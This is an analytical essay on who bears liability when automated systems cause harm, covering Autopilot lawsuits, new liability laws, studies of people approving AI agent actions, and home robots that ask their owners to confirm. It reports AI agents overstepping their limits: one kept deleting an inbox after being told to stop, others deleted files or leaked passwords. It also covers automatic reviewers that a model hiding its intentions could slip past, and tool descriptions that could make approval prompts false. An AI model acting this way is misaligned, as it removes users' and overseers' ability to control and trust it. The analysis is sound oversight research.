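The court could also order a new trial, and Tesla has separately asked for a reduction in the compensation.

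### What settlements and prosecutors hide

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). If it had accepted, there would have been no public finding of Tesla's share of the fault.

Tesla settled another Autopilot case on confidential terms in September 2026, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. Genesis Mendoza Martinez, 31, died in 2023 when his Model S, travelling at about 70 mph, hit a fire truck parked across a California freeway. His brother, a passenger, was seriously injured. The lawsuit alleged that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled Mendoza about what Autopilot could do. In May 2025 a judge let that claim proceed and called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading".

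Lambert describes Benavides as the one fatal case that Tesla failed to settle before a jury decided it. But Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that Tesla had already won a trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. If a company settles its weakest cases and fights its strongest ones, it will win more trials than its conduct deserves, and the public verdicts will make drivers look more responsible than they were. The bias could also run the other way, because a company may settle a weak claim against it when fighting would cost more. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing the settlement terms.

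It is also hard to show that an operator had little control, because the manufacturer often holds the data. In Benavides, an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. According to Electrek, Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Two months earlier, Tesla had argued that the accusation of a cover-up was false and had prejudiced the jury.

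Prosecutors also influence who is held liable by choosing whom to charge. A driver holding a phone is simple to explain to a jury, whereas a company's decision about software involves many people, most of whom never meant to risk anyone's life. In the Uber case, the prosecutor who saw no basis for charging the company did not explain why. French prosecutors did pursue Airbus and Air France, so whether companies are charged depends partly on national law and on how persistent the victims' families are.

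### Cars with nobody in the driver's seat

When a company removes the driver, prosecutors lose the person they would normally charge. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reportedly settled with her for at least $8 million. It also admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was for concealing the dragging, so it does not establish whether anyone was criminally careless in designing the taxi.

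In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance instead.

Liability could again fall on individual operators when companies use safety drivers or remote supervisors. A safety driver can be prosecuted like any other driver, as Vasquez was. A remote supervisor's position is less clear, especially if she only advises the car and cannot steer or brake it. If she watches several taxis at once, her employer also determines how much attention she can give each one.

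### Laws that move liability

Three recent laws change who answers for an automated system.

**The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024** defines a "user in charge" as someone in the car who could take control but is not driving. While an authorized self-driving feature is on, this person generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The company behind the feature answers to regulators for the driving and commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information. If a car needs no user in charge, a licensed company must oversee the journey.

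The immunity would not have helped McGee or Riad, because it applies only to cars that can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring them, which Autopilot could not do. It also ends if the user has not taken over by the end of a set "transition period" after the car asks her to. This period is a legal version of the time budget, and if regulators made it too short, slower drivers would lose their immunity before they could regain control. That would repeat the problem Elish found in autopilot certification.

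A 2018 UK law makes the insurer compensate victims when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, so victims don't have to prove whether the user or the software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The 2024 Act became law in May of that year, but most of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the immunity is not yet in force.

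Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A warehouse operator, for example, could not avoid liability by arguing that its automated carts had learned to take unsafe shortcuts on their own.

The law bars defendants from blaming the AI, which closes one version of the responsibility gap, but it does little about moral crumple zones. Defendants can still argue that someone else was at fault, so a company now has more reason to blame the human supervisor. The law also covers people who use AI, so a supervisor sued by the victim can't blame the AI either.

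**The revised EU Product Liability Directive** does more for victims. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects even if they were not careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Both rules would help an injured person who doesn't have the data.

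Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot pay a victim less on the grounds that a third party contributed to the harm. If a defective cart injures a worker after the supervisor missed an alarm, the manufacturer owes the worker full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of the money from others later. Under Florida's approach, the same manufacturer would pay only for its own share of the fault. The directive still allows the victim's own fault to reduce the payment, so an injured driver in McGee's position would have less protection than a bystander.

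The directive has been in force since December 2024, but it covers only products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules.

### Does operator liability make people more careful?

Tesla argues that holding manufacturers liable for reckless drivers creates the wrong incentives. If adding one safety feature exposes a company to lawsuits for not adding three more, the company may decide to add none. The concern is reasonable, because a manufacturer that sells a car without Autopilot can't lose a lawsuit about how Autopilot monitors drivers. Some drivers would then crash because their cars lacked driver assistance, and those crashes would not come before a jury.

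Holding operators liable also gives them a reason to watch the road. Riad and McGee could each have prevented a crash by doing so, with almost no effort, and no engineer could do it for them. Criminal penalties matter most for people without much money. A driver with $20,000 in savings has no more reason to fear an $86 million judgment than a $20,000 one, but the threat of prison can still deter him.

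The threat of a lawsuit was unlikely to change McGee's habits, though. He already risked his own life each time he looked away, and 23 strikeouts had not stopped him. The threat would have even less effect on an operator who wants to pay attention and can't, as in the monitoring experiments.

Operator liability can also weaken the manufacturer's incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver-monitoring system would cost a carmaker $50 million a year and prevent $100 million a year in injuries to bystanders. The system is worth installing, but if juries assign 67 percent of the fault to drivers and the company pays only its own share, leaving the system out costs the company $33 million a year in damages, $17 million less than installing it. If the company had to pay victims in full, as the EU directive requires for defective products, it would install the system.

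Punitive damages can also correct the incentive, but much less predictably. In Benavides, they raised what Tesla owed from a third of the victims' losses to nearly twice those losses. A carmaker deciding whether to suspend Autopilot for a driver with 23 strikeouts would have to guess which amount a future jury will choose.

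## How people approve the actions of AI software agents

The drivers in these lawsuits had to notice danger while the car kept moving. A person who approves an AI agent's actions has an easier job in one respect, because the agent waits for her answer before acting. If human oversight fails here too, lack of time can't be the main reason.

These agents also provide the best evidence on machines that need a user's consent, because so many people use them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a small survey from April 2026 in which 59 percent of software developers used AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent products, 15 of which ask the user for approval while they work. Most of the research is about coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer.

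### What a permission prompt shows

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent edits some files and then needs to run a command that downloads a missing component. It stops and shows her the command, sometimes with a short description. Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but requests approval for certain steps. OpenAI's examples are editing files outside the sandbox and visiting a new website.

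Some agents also offer a permanent "always allow" option. This saves clicks, but the user is consenting to actions she hasn't seen yet. Wang and colleagues point out that these permissions accumulate and the products offer no good way to narrow them.

The approval prompt usually doesn't show which files the command will change, what other programs it will start, or how the request relates to the agent's earlier steps. Users may also have less authority than the settings suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automatic check had approved it. The user could prevent this only by withdrawing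 Claude's access to the tool completely. An unwanted draft is harmless, but the user believed that Claude would not act without her approval.

An instruction to ask before acting is even weaker if nothing enforces it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

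### How many bad actions people approve

Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action individually. They spent about eight seconds on each action and let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they reviewed in total, or 40 percent.

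That figure probably overstates how often they made a mistake, because an action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action, the share falls to 32 percent. But 12 people let the assistant read their private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. No real messages or files were at risk, so the participants may have been less careful than usual.

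Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment with a worse result. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

Anthropic used this result to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects. An engineer protecting her own work would probably catch more, but she would have to do several times better than the testers for her approval to be a reliable safeguard.

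### Too many prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests with less scrutiny as they accumulate. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were clicking quickly from the start. Still, the drop resembles the decline in the monitoring experiments described earlier.

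Fifty prompts is not many. Wang and colleagues note that one request, such as reorganizing a program's login code, can produce dozens. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. In a follow-up survey, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions:

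- 48 percent said they read requests carefully.
- 34 percent said they had become less careful over time.
- 21 percent said they approve by default.

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the first figure is probably too high and the other two too low. About three-quarters of respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, which is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous.

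Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users' 39 percent rejection rate for the plans Claude presents before it starts work is more informative. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Either difference could explain why people engage with them, but users may also have stronger opinions about plans than about commands.

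Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully check the code agents write, the figure was 61 percent. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, compared with 43 percent among the rest. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved most types of action without close review more often than others. The survey can't explain the link with awareness. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also be more tired of prompts, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

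Many users eventually turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including deleted home directories and leaked passwords. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. The reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about clicking "no" when nothing bad happened.

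A user who switches the prompts off chooses freely and can foresee some of the risk, so the tracing argument applies to her much as it does to the monitor who picks up a phone. But Anthropic reports that 62 percent of its users have either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. That share is much closer to the case where eighty in a hundred warehouse supervisors would pick up the phone than to the case where five would. Anthropic, which is in the employer's position here, also provided the option to skip the prompts.

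### Prompts that do not show consequences

Even a well-rested user who sees only one prompt can approve a disastrous action if the prompt leaves out important information. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command that runs a setup script. The user sees the script's name, but approving the command permits everything inside the script. Similarly, a programmer may approve a command to build her program without knowing that a component written by a stranger will read her private login keys during the build.

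Being more careful wouldn't help her, because the information isn't on the screen. She has time and authority, and she may be paying full attention, but she is in much the same position as the Therac-25 technicians, whose display was false. Unlike the technicians, who couldn't inspect their machine, she could read the script, but checking every command this way would take longer than doing the work herself.

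Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without looking closely. These lists may help by giving people something concrete to check, but the developers who read them may also just be more careful.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

Some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send email, and the file has an ordinary name. Each step looks acceptable, but together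 they would give the auditor the full invoice rows, which the user prohibited.

An approval prompt that describes only the last step, however clearly, can't show the user how that step connects to earlier ones. Asking about every step doesn't solve the problem, because the user has to remember a request from twenty minutes ago and connect it to the current one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer. It recommends asking for human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

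### Testing a better prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a different prompt would help. They showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
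| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt would show that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The user would then decide whether sending it would break her instructions.

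Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and any further benefit from organizing them around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests when the facts were organized this way than with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

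Better prompts also take longer to read and lead people to refuse more legitimate requests. That matters more in real work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. If an agent made 1,000 requests, five of them unsafe, and people behaved as they did in the study, then with the short description they would approve about three of the five and wrongly refuse about 83 legitimate requests. With the consequence prompt, they would approve about one of the five but wrongly refuse about 141 legitimate requests, and reviewing would take roughly nine hours instead of four and a half. The extra time and refusals are worthwhile if the unsafe action would empty a bank account but not if it would overwrite a temporary file, so it makes sense to save the consequence prompt for serious actions. People might also become less attentive when almost every request is safe, which this study could not test.

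### Rules set in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide beforehand. In Yan's study, a second group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who set rules let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions, or 60 percent, compared with 40 percent for the people who approved each action separately. This was mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions. Yan's study can't show why they were so lenient. Perhaps having set some rules made them feel protected, since they felt about as much in control as everyone else.

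Choosing "ask" was understandable for money, because the day included both a ride the user needed and a lounge pass she had not requested. It worked badly for private information, where every action in the simulation was an overreach. "Never" would have blocked all of these actions without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. When people set the rule, they could not have known that every action would be an overreach.

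The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but they did not reliably save people time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Yan assigned participants at random at first but put all the later recruits in the rules group, which weakens the comparison. The result was similar among the original participants, although only 16 of them had set rules. More specific rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might work better than four broad categories.

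### Automatic review

Anthropic and OpenAI now use a second AI model to check an agent's riskier actions, so the agent only occasionally has to ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Without the second model, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The second model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, and the other three reached the user.

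In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of agents going too far and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

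Anthropic admitted that automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It still made automatic review the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, because few people are that careful. It advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Both companies were testing their own products. Yan cites an independent stress test in which Anthropic's reviewer missed some actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer offers no guarantee and could miss a model that hides its intentions behind harmless-looking requests.

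Keeping a person as a backup seems to add little. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer alone would have stopped 937 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. A third group of 44 people in Yan's study saw only the ten actions that an automatic reviewer had not approved, including all seven overreaching ones. They still let through 46 percent of the overreaching actions, so seeing fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Eighteen prompts may have been too few to tire anyone in the first place.

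### Reviewing the result instead of the request

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work first and asking the user for approval afterwards. Their file system holds all of an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

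Reviewing changes after the agent makes them gives the user better information than approving commands in advance, because she sees what actually changed. She also makes one decision instead of many small ones, though she could still accept a long list of changes without reading it. Undoing changes can't reverse a leak, such as a password disclosed to a stranger, so the file system still requires her approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

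### What carries over to physical machines

The three problems with prompts could all arise with a physical machine too, because they depend on the person and the request. A warehouse supervisor who approves 200 cart movements a day will probably stop reading the prompts. The prompt "move pallet to bay 6" doesn't show that the pallet is badly stacked. And the supervisor may approve parking places for two carts that are each reasonable but together block a fire exit.

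Software agents can often wait for approval. A file that an agent proposes to delete will be the same an hour later, but an automated cart that stops in an aisle to ask a question may be in the way. If the cart asks before setting off, a worker may step into its path after the supervisor has approved the route, so approval has to be combined with another protection that works while the cart is moving.

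Software can also sometimes undo its mistakes, though less often than people might expect. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40 percent of it was not. A supervisor can't have a cart try its route in a temporary area and then reject the result if it hits a ladder. A simulation could show her the planned route, but only with the obstacles that the cart's sensors had detected. However, she may be able to see that the pallet is about to fall, and so learn more by looking than a programmer can from the name of a script.

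## Whether owner confirmation of robot actions would repeat the pattern

If a home robot asked before it acted, its owner would be approving physical actions near people. The robotics company 1X is taking deposits for NEO, a humanoid home robot that works autonomously by default. It is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and can lift 154 pounds, according to 1X's *NEO*. Buyers pay $20,000, or $499 a month, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reported that the company planned to deliver the first robots to American homes by the end of 2026.

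Owner confirmation would require a robot like this to get its owner's consent before it performs an action or a class of actions. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, often wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, so that it would not surprise or hurt anyone. They also wanted it to explain where it was going and why.

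### Five forms of consent

Suppose the owner wants a robot to clear the table after dinner. Her consent could take several forms:

- **A whole task.** She approves "clear the table", and the robot does everything that follows from it.
- **Each step.** The robot asks before it picks up each plate.
- **Risky actions only.** The robot asks before it handles the carving knife or a pan of hot oil.
- **Standing consent.** She agrees once that the robot may clear the table every evening.
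- **A stop button.** The robot doesn't ask, but she can halt it.

A stop button is not strictly confirmation, because it puts the owner "on the loop", able to interrupt the robot but not required to approve its actions first. A manufacturer could easily offer it along with any of the other options.

NEO's advertised use is closest to standing consent. The owner gives the robot a list of chores and a time to do them, and comes back to a cleaner home. For a chore NEO doesn't know, she can schedule an expert from 1X to guide the robot remotely. She then consents to a session in which a stranger helps decide how the robot moves, and that stranger is another person others could blame.

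### The lane change that drivers had to confirm

Elish discussed an early version of owner confirmation, Tesla's 2015 proposal that the driver "sign off" on each automated lane change with the turn signal. She quoted Elon Musk's warning that the company's new steering software was "not a case of abdicating responsibility", and observed that the driver remained fully responsible.

Tesla later sold a feature of this kind. According to Tesla's manual page *Navigate on Autopilot*, the car displays a prompt to confirm a lane change, which the driver does with the turn signal or the Autopilot stalk. If she hasn't responded after three seconds, a chime reminds her.

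A lane change is well suited to confirmation because it can usually wait, the driver can check the next lane herself, and the car stays in its lane if she does nothing. Tesla still made confirmation optional the year after it introduced Navigate on Autopilot. In *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019), Tesla said that cars had completed more than 9 million suggested lane changes and that drivers could now let the car change lanes without confirmation. A chime or a vibrating steering wheel would warn drivers of a lane change, and they could cancel it. Tesla said they remained responsible for the car "at all times".

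Tesla reported that the versions with and without confirmation were comparably safe "when used properly". If that is right, confirmation had added little safety, perhaps because drivers who were watching could cancel a bad lane change just as well as refuse it. But Tesla had little evidence, because drivers had covered only about half a million miles without confirmation, and serious crashes are too rare for that distance to reveal much. The phrase "when used properly" also excludes drivers who used the feature improperly, for whom the change was most likely to matter.

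International rules have changed in the same direction. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, contained detailed rules for maneuvers that the driver confirms but only a blank placeholder for those the car starts by itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists an amendment, since adopted, that allows car-initiated maneuvers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, during talks on further changes in 2026, Norway's representative worried that such maneuvers, together with hands-off driving, might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

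The driver's responsibility stayed the same throughout, so confirmation did not create it. According to the regulation's introduction, cars may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules when they propose or start a maneuver, and the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". While confirmation lasted, it gave the driver an easy way to block a maneuver. Nobody now expects a home robot's owner to supervise every movement of a machine that does chores while she is out, so a prompt could create a responsibility that she didn't have before.

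### What a five-second answer covers

NEO's hands can move at up to 8 meters per second, according to 1X. If a robot like this sends its motors 50 commands a second and normally moves its hand at a gentle 0.5 meters per second, it could send 250 commands and move its hand 2.5 meters while an owner takes five seconds to read and answer a prompt.

The robot has to stop while it waits for its owner's approval, because otherwise most actions would be over before she answered. But it can't stop for every command. Approving one second of movement would take her more than four minutes, and approving a ten-minute chore would take nearly 42 hours. She also couldn't judge the commands, since each one might only change the angle of an elbow slightly.

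Her consent therefore has to cover something larger, such as "put the pan in the sink". The robot's software then chooses the grip, speed and path, and adjusts them as it goes. Two paths might both get the pan to the sink, one passing behind a child's chair and the other over the child's head. If the robot takes the second path and spills hot oil on the child, the record will show that the owner approved the action, even though she consented only to the goal and had no say in the movement that caused the injury.

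A preview of the movement could narrow this gap. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), participants judged whether a robot arm would hit something. They did this in three ways:

- watching the real arm move and pressing a button to stop it
- looking at the planned movement on a desktop monitor
- wearing a headset that showed the planned movement in the real room

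When participants used the monitor or the headset, the arm stayed still while they decided. *ROS2MR* (2026) reports that the 32 participants were faster and more accurate with the headset than with the monitor. Few people will put on a headset to have their table cleared, but a robot could project its path onto the floor or show it on a phone. The preview would still become outdated if the child stood up.

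A stop button avoids the problem of describing a movement in advance, because the owner can see it. The warehouse supervisor described earlier needed 1.8 seconds to stop a cart when she was already looking at it. This is how far a robot would move in that time, and in the five seconds needed to answer a prompt:

| Movement | Speed | In 1.8 seconds | In 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, gentle pace (assumed) | 0.5 m/s | 0.9 m | 2.5 m |
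| Walking | 1.4 m/s | 2.5 m | 7 m |
| Hand, top speed | 8 m/s | 14.4 m | 40 m |

At top speed, the robot's hand would cover a reach of 70 centimeters in less than a tenth of a second, long before anyone could press a button. At the gentle pace, the same reach takes 1.4 seconds, so the owner would still be slightly too late unless she saw the danger before the hand began to move. She might have time to stop the robot if it were walking towards the stairs from across the room.

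### One harmful action every 50 days

The owner would also have very little practice at refusing. If the robot asked for approval 200 times a day and one action in 10,000 were harmful, she would see a harmful request about once every 50 days, after approving roughly 10,000 harmless ones. If each prompt took five seconds, she would spend nearly 17 minutes a day answering them.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55 percent of unsafe requests with a short description and 24 percent with the best prompt. At those rates, about two to four of the seven harmful requests a year would go ahead. The real number would probably be higher, because half the requests in that study were unsafe, a much larger share than owners would see.

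The obvious remedy is to ask only about risky actions. This helps if the robot can tell which actions those are. Assume that an owner who answers 200 prompts a day misses half of the harmful ones, and that an owner who answers only ten misses a quarter. Out of every 1,000 harmful actions across many homes, the results would be:

| | Robot asks about everything | Robot asks about 10 actions a day and flags 90% of the harmful ones | Robot asks about 10 actions a day and flags 50% of the harmful ones |
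|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown to the owner | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Shown, and approved anyway | 500 | 225 | 125 |
| Total carried out | 500 | 325 | 625 |

With these numbers, a robot that asks less often is safer only if it flags more than two-thirds of the harmful actions. If it flags fewer, the owner has an easier job but more people get hurt. The engineer who decides what counts as risky can therefore affect safety more than a careful owner.

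Robots may not yet be good at judging which actions are dangerous. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which even the most safety-conscious robot planner refused only 10 percent of hazardous tasks. Newer models may do better. A manufacturer could also use fixed rules, such as always asking before the robot touches a knife, a stove or medicine. These rules are easy to check, but they miss dangers that depend on the situation, such as a laundry basket left at the top of the stairs.

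### How much control each form gives

The four conditions of control give different results for each form:

| Form | Time | Information | Authority | Attention and skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | Plenty, before the robot starts | She knows the goal but not the movements | She can refuse the task but can't choose how the robot does it | Good, because she makes few decisions |
| Each step | Enough if the robot can wait safely | Better, especially with a preview | She can refuse any step | Poor after many prompts |
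| Risky actions only | Enough if the robot can wait safely | Depends on how well the robot recognizes and explains the danger | Only over the actions it flags | Fairly good if prompts are rare |
| Standing consent | Plenty when she agrees, none later | She can't know what the room will look like | She can withdraw consent, if she remembers giving it | None when the robot acts |
| Stop button | Often too little | She sees the movement but not the plan | Real, if the button works and is within reach | She has to keep watching |

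Information is the condition least well met in most of these cases. An owner knows whether she wants the table cleared, but she has little basis for judging whether the robot's grip on a wet glass will hold. The manufacturer should judge that, since it can test the grip thousands of times.

Combining forms of oversight would work better than using any single one. The owner could approve the task, the robot could ask again before the few dangerous steps, and she could press a stop button if she noticed a problem. But each addition also gives other people one more thing to blame her for not using.

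### When the request is false

The discussion so far has assumed that the prompt is accurate, even if incomplete. An attacker who misleads the robot could make the prompt false. The owner might approve "take the parcel to the hall" while the robot unlocks the front door. The attacker could have changed the robot's plan after she approved it, or changed the description she saw.

Software agents already have a version of this weakness. Yan points out that agents can connect to tools from many independent developers, and no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description fully match what it does. A malicious developer could hide a dangerous ability behind a harmless name. If a robot used such tools to control locks or appliances, its confirmation prompts to the owner could repeat the false description.

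Being careful would not help the owner here unless she was standing next to the robot. She could have an hour to decide and full authority to refuse, and still approve the wrong thing. The record would then show that she approved the action, and an investigator who saw only that record might conclude that she let the burglar in.

The record would be much fairer if it contained both the exact request the owner saw and the movements the robot made, since a mismatch would show that she had not approved what happened. She would also need access to the record, since the manufacturer may hold the data, as Tesla did in the Key Largo case. It would be better still if a separate part of the robot, which the attacker had not compromised, compared the movements with the approved request and stopped the robot when they differed.

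### What manufacturers' terms already assign to owners

The experiments on manual modes found that people tend to blame someone who could in theory have overridden a machine. An approval button would probably have a similar effect, perhaps a stronger one, because an owner who presses "approve" has acted, whereas the car owner in those experiments had only left the manual mode off. Manufacturers could also use their contracts to make the owner responsible.

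Some robot contracts already lean toward holding the user responsible. Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale* for Stretch 4, a wheeled robot, make safety while using the product the user's "own responsibility" and disclaim the company's responsibility for injuries as far as the law allows. The buyer also accepts liability for losses arising from their "acts or omissions" relating to the robot. Hello Robot sells Stretch 4 only to professionals for evaluation outside the home, so these terms are not representative of what a family would have to accept.

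Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the safe use of Spot, a four-legged robot, depends on the customer following the robot's documentation. The company does not intend Spot for use in homes or near children, except as the documentation provides.

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) for its home robot NEO limit the company's total liability to the amount of the deposit, currently $200. This limit applies to pre-orders, and buyers must agree to separate terms of sale when they purchase the robot, so it does not show what an injured owner could recover. In a provision more relevant to safety, 1X states that its published specifications are only a general illustration and not a warranty.

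Neither 1X's pre-order terms nor Hello Robot's terms mention the approval of individual actions, so the worry that manufacturers will use owners' consent against them is a prediction. But manufacturers would need little new contract language to do this. If a home robot's contract made the owner liable for her acts and omissions, the manufacturer could use the approval record to argue that pressing "approve" was an act and failing to press "stop" was an omission.

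Such a contract would bind only the owner, so an injured guest could still sue the manufacturer. If the owner herself is hurt, a court may reduce her compensation for her own fault.

### Why a home robot could turn out better

The owner's most important advantage over the operators in the earlier cases is that the robot can often wait. A plane without airspeed readings keeps flying and a car keeps rolling, but a robot holding a plate can stand still for as long as the owner takes to answer. Robots can't always pause safely, for example when they are halfway down the stairs with a heavy box or have just lit the stove, so they should ask before starting such tasks.

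Refusing also usually does little harm. If the owner says no, the plates stay on the table. A driver who suddenly has to take over from her car has no such safe option, because doing nothing is dangerous. The owner can therefore reasonably refuse any request that seems odd, at least until refusals become frequent. Someone who has paid $20,000 to avoid housework will not want to explain every evening why the robot may not touch the plates.

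Owners know things about their homes that manufacturers cannot. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about control over household robots, includes a task in which a robot helps make a snack for a child with allergies. A parent who sees "peanut butter" in the request can prevent a serious injury in a second, without knowing anything about robotics. Confirmation works best here because the danger lies in the robot's goal, which the owner understands, rather than in its movement.

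The owner also chose to buy the robot and picks its tasks, whereas the warehouse supervisor may have only needed a job. That makes it fairer to hold the owner responsible for some things, such as sending the robot to carry hot oil through a room full of toddlers, but it doesn't make her responsible for a faulty grip. The toddlers had no part in these decisions, and her consent does not count as theirs.

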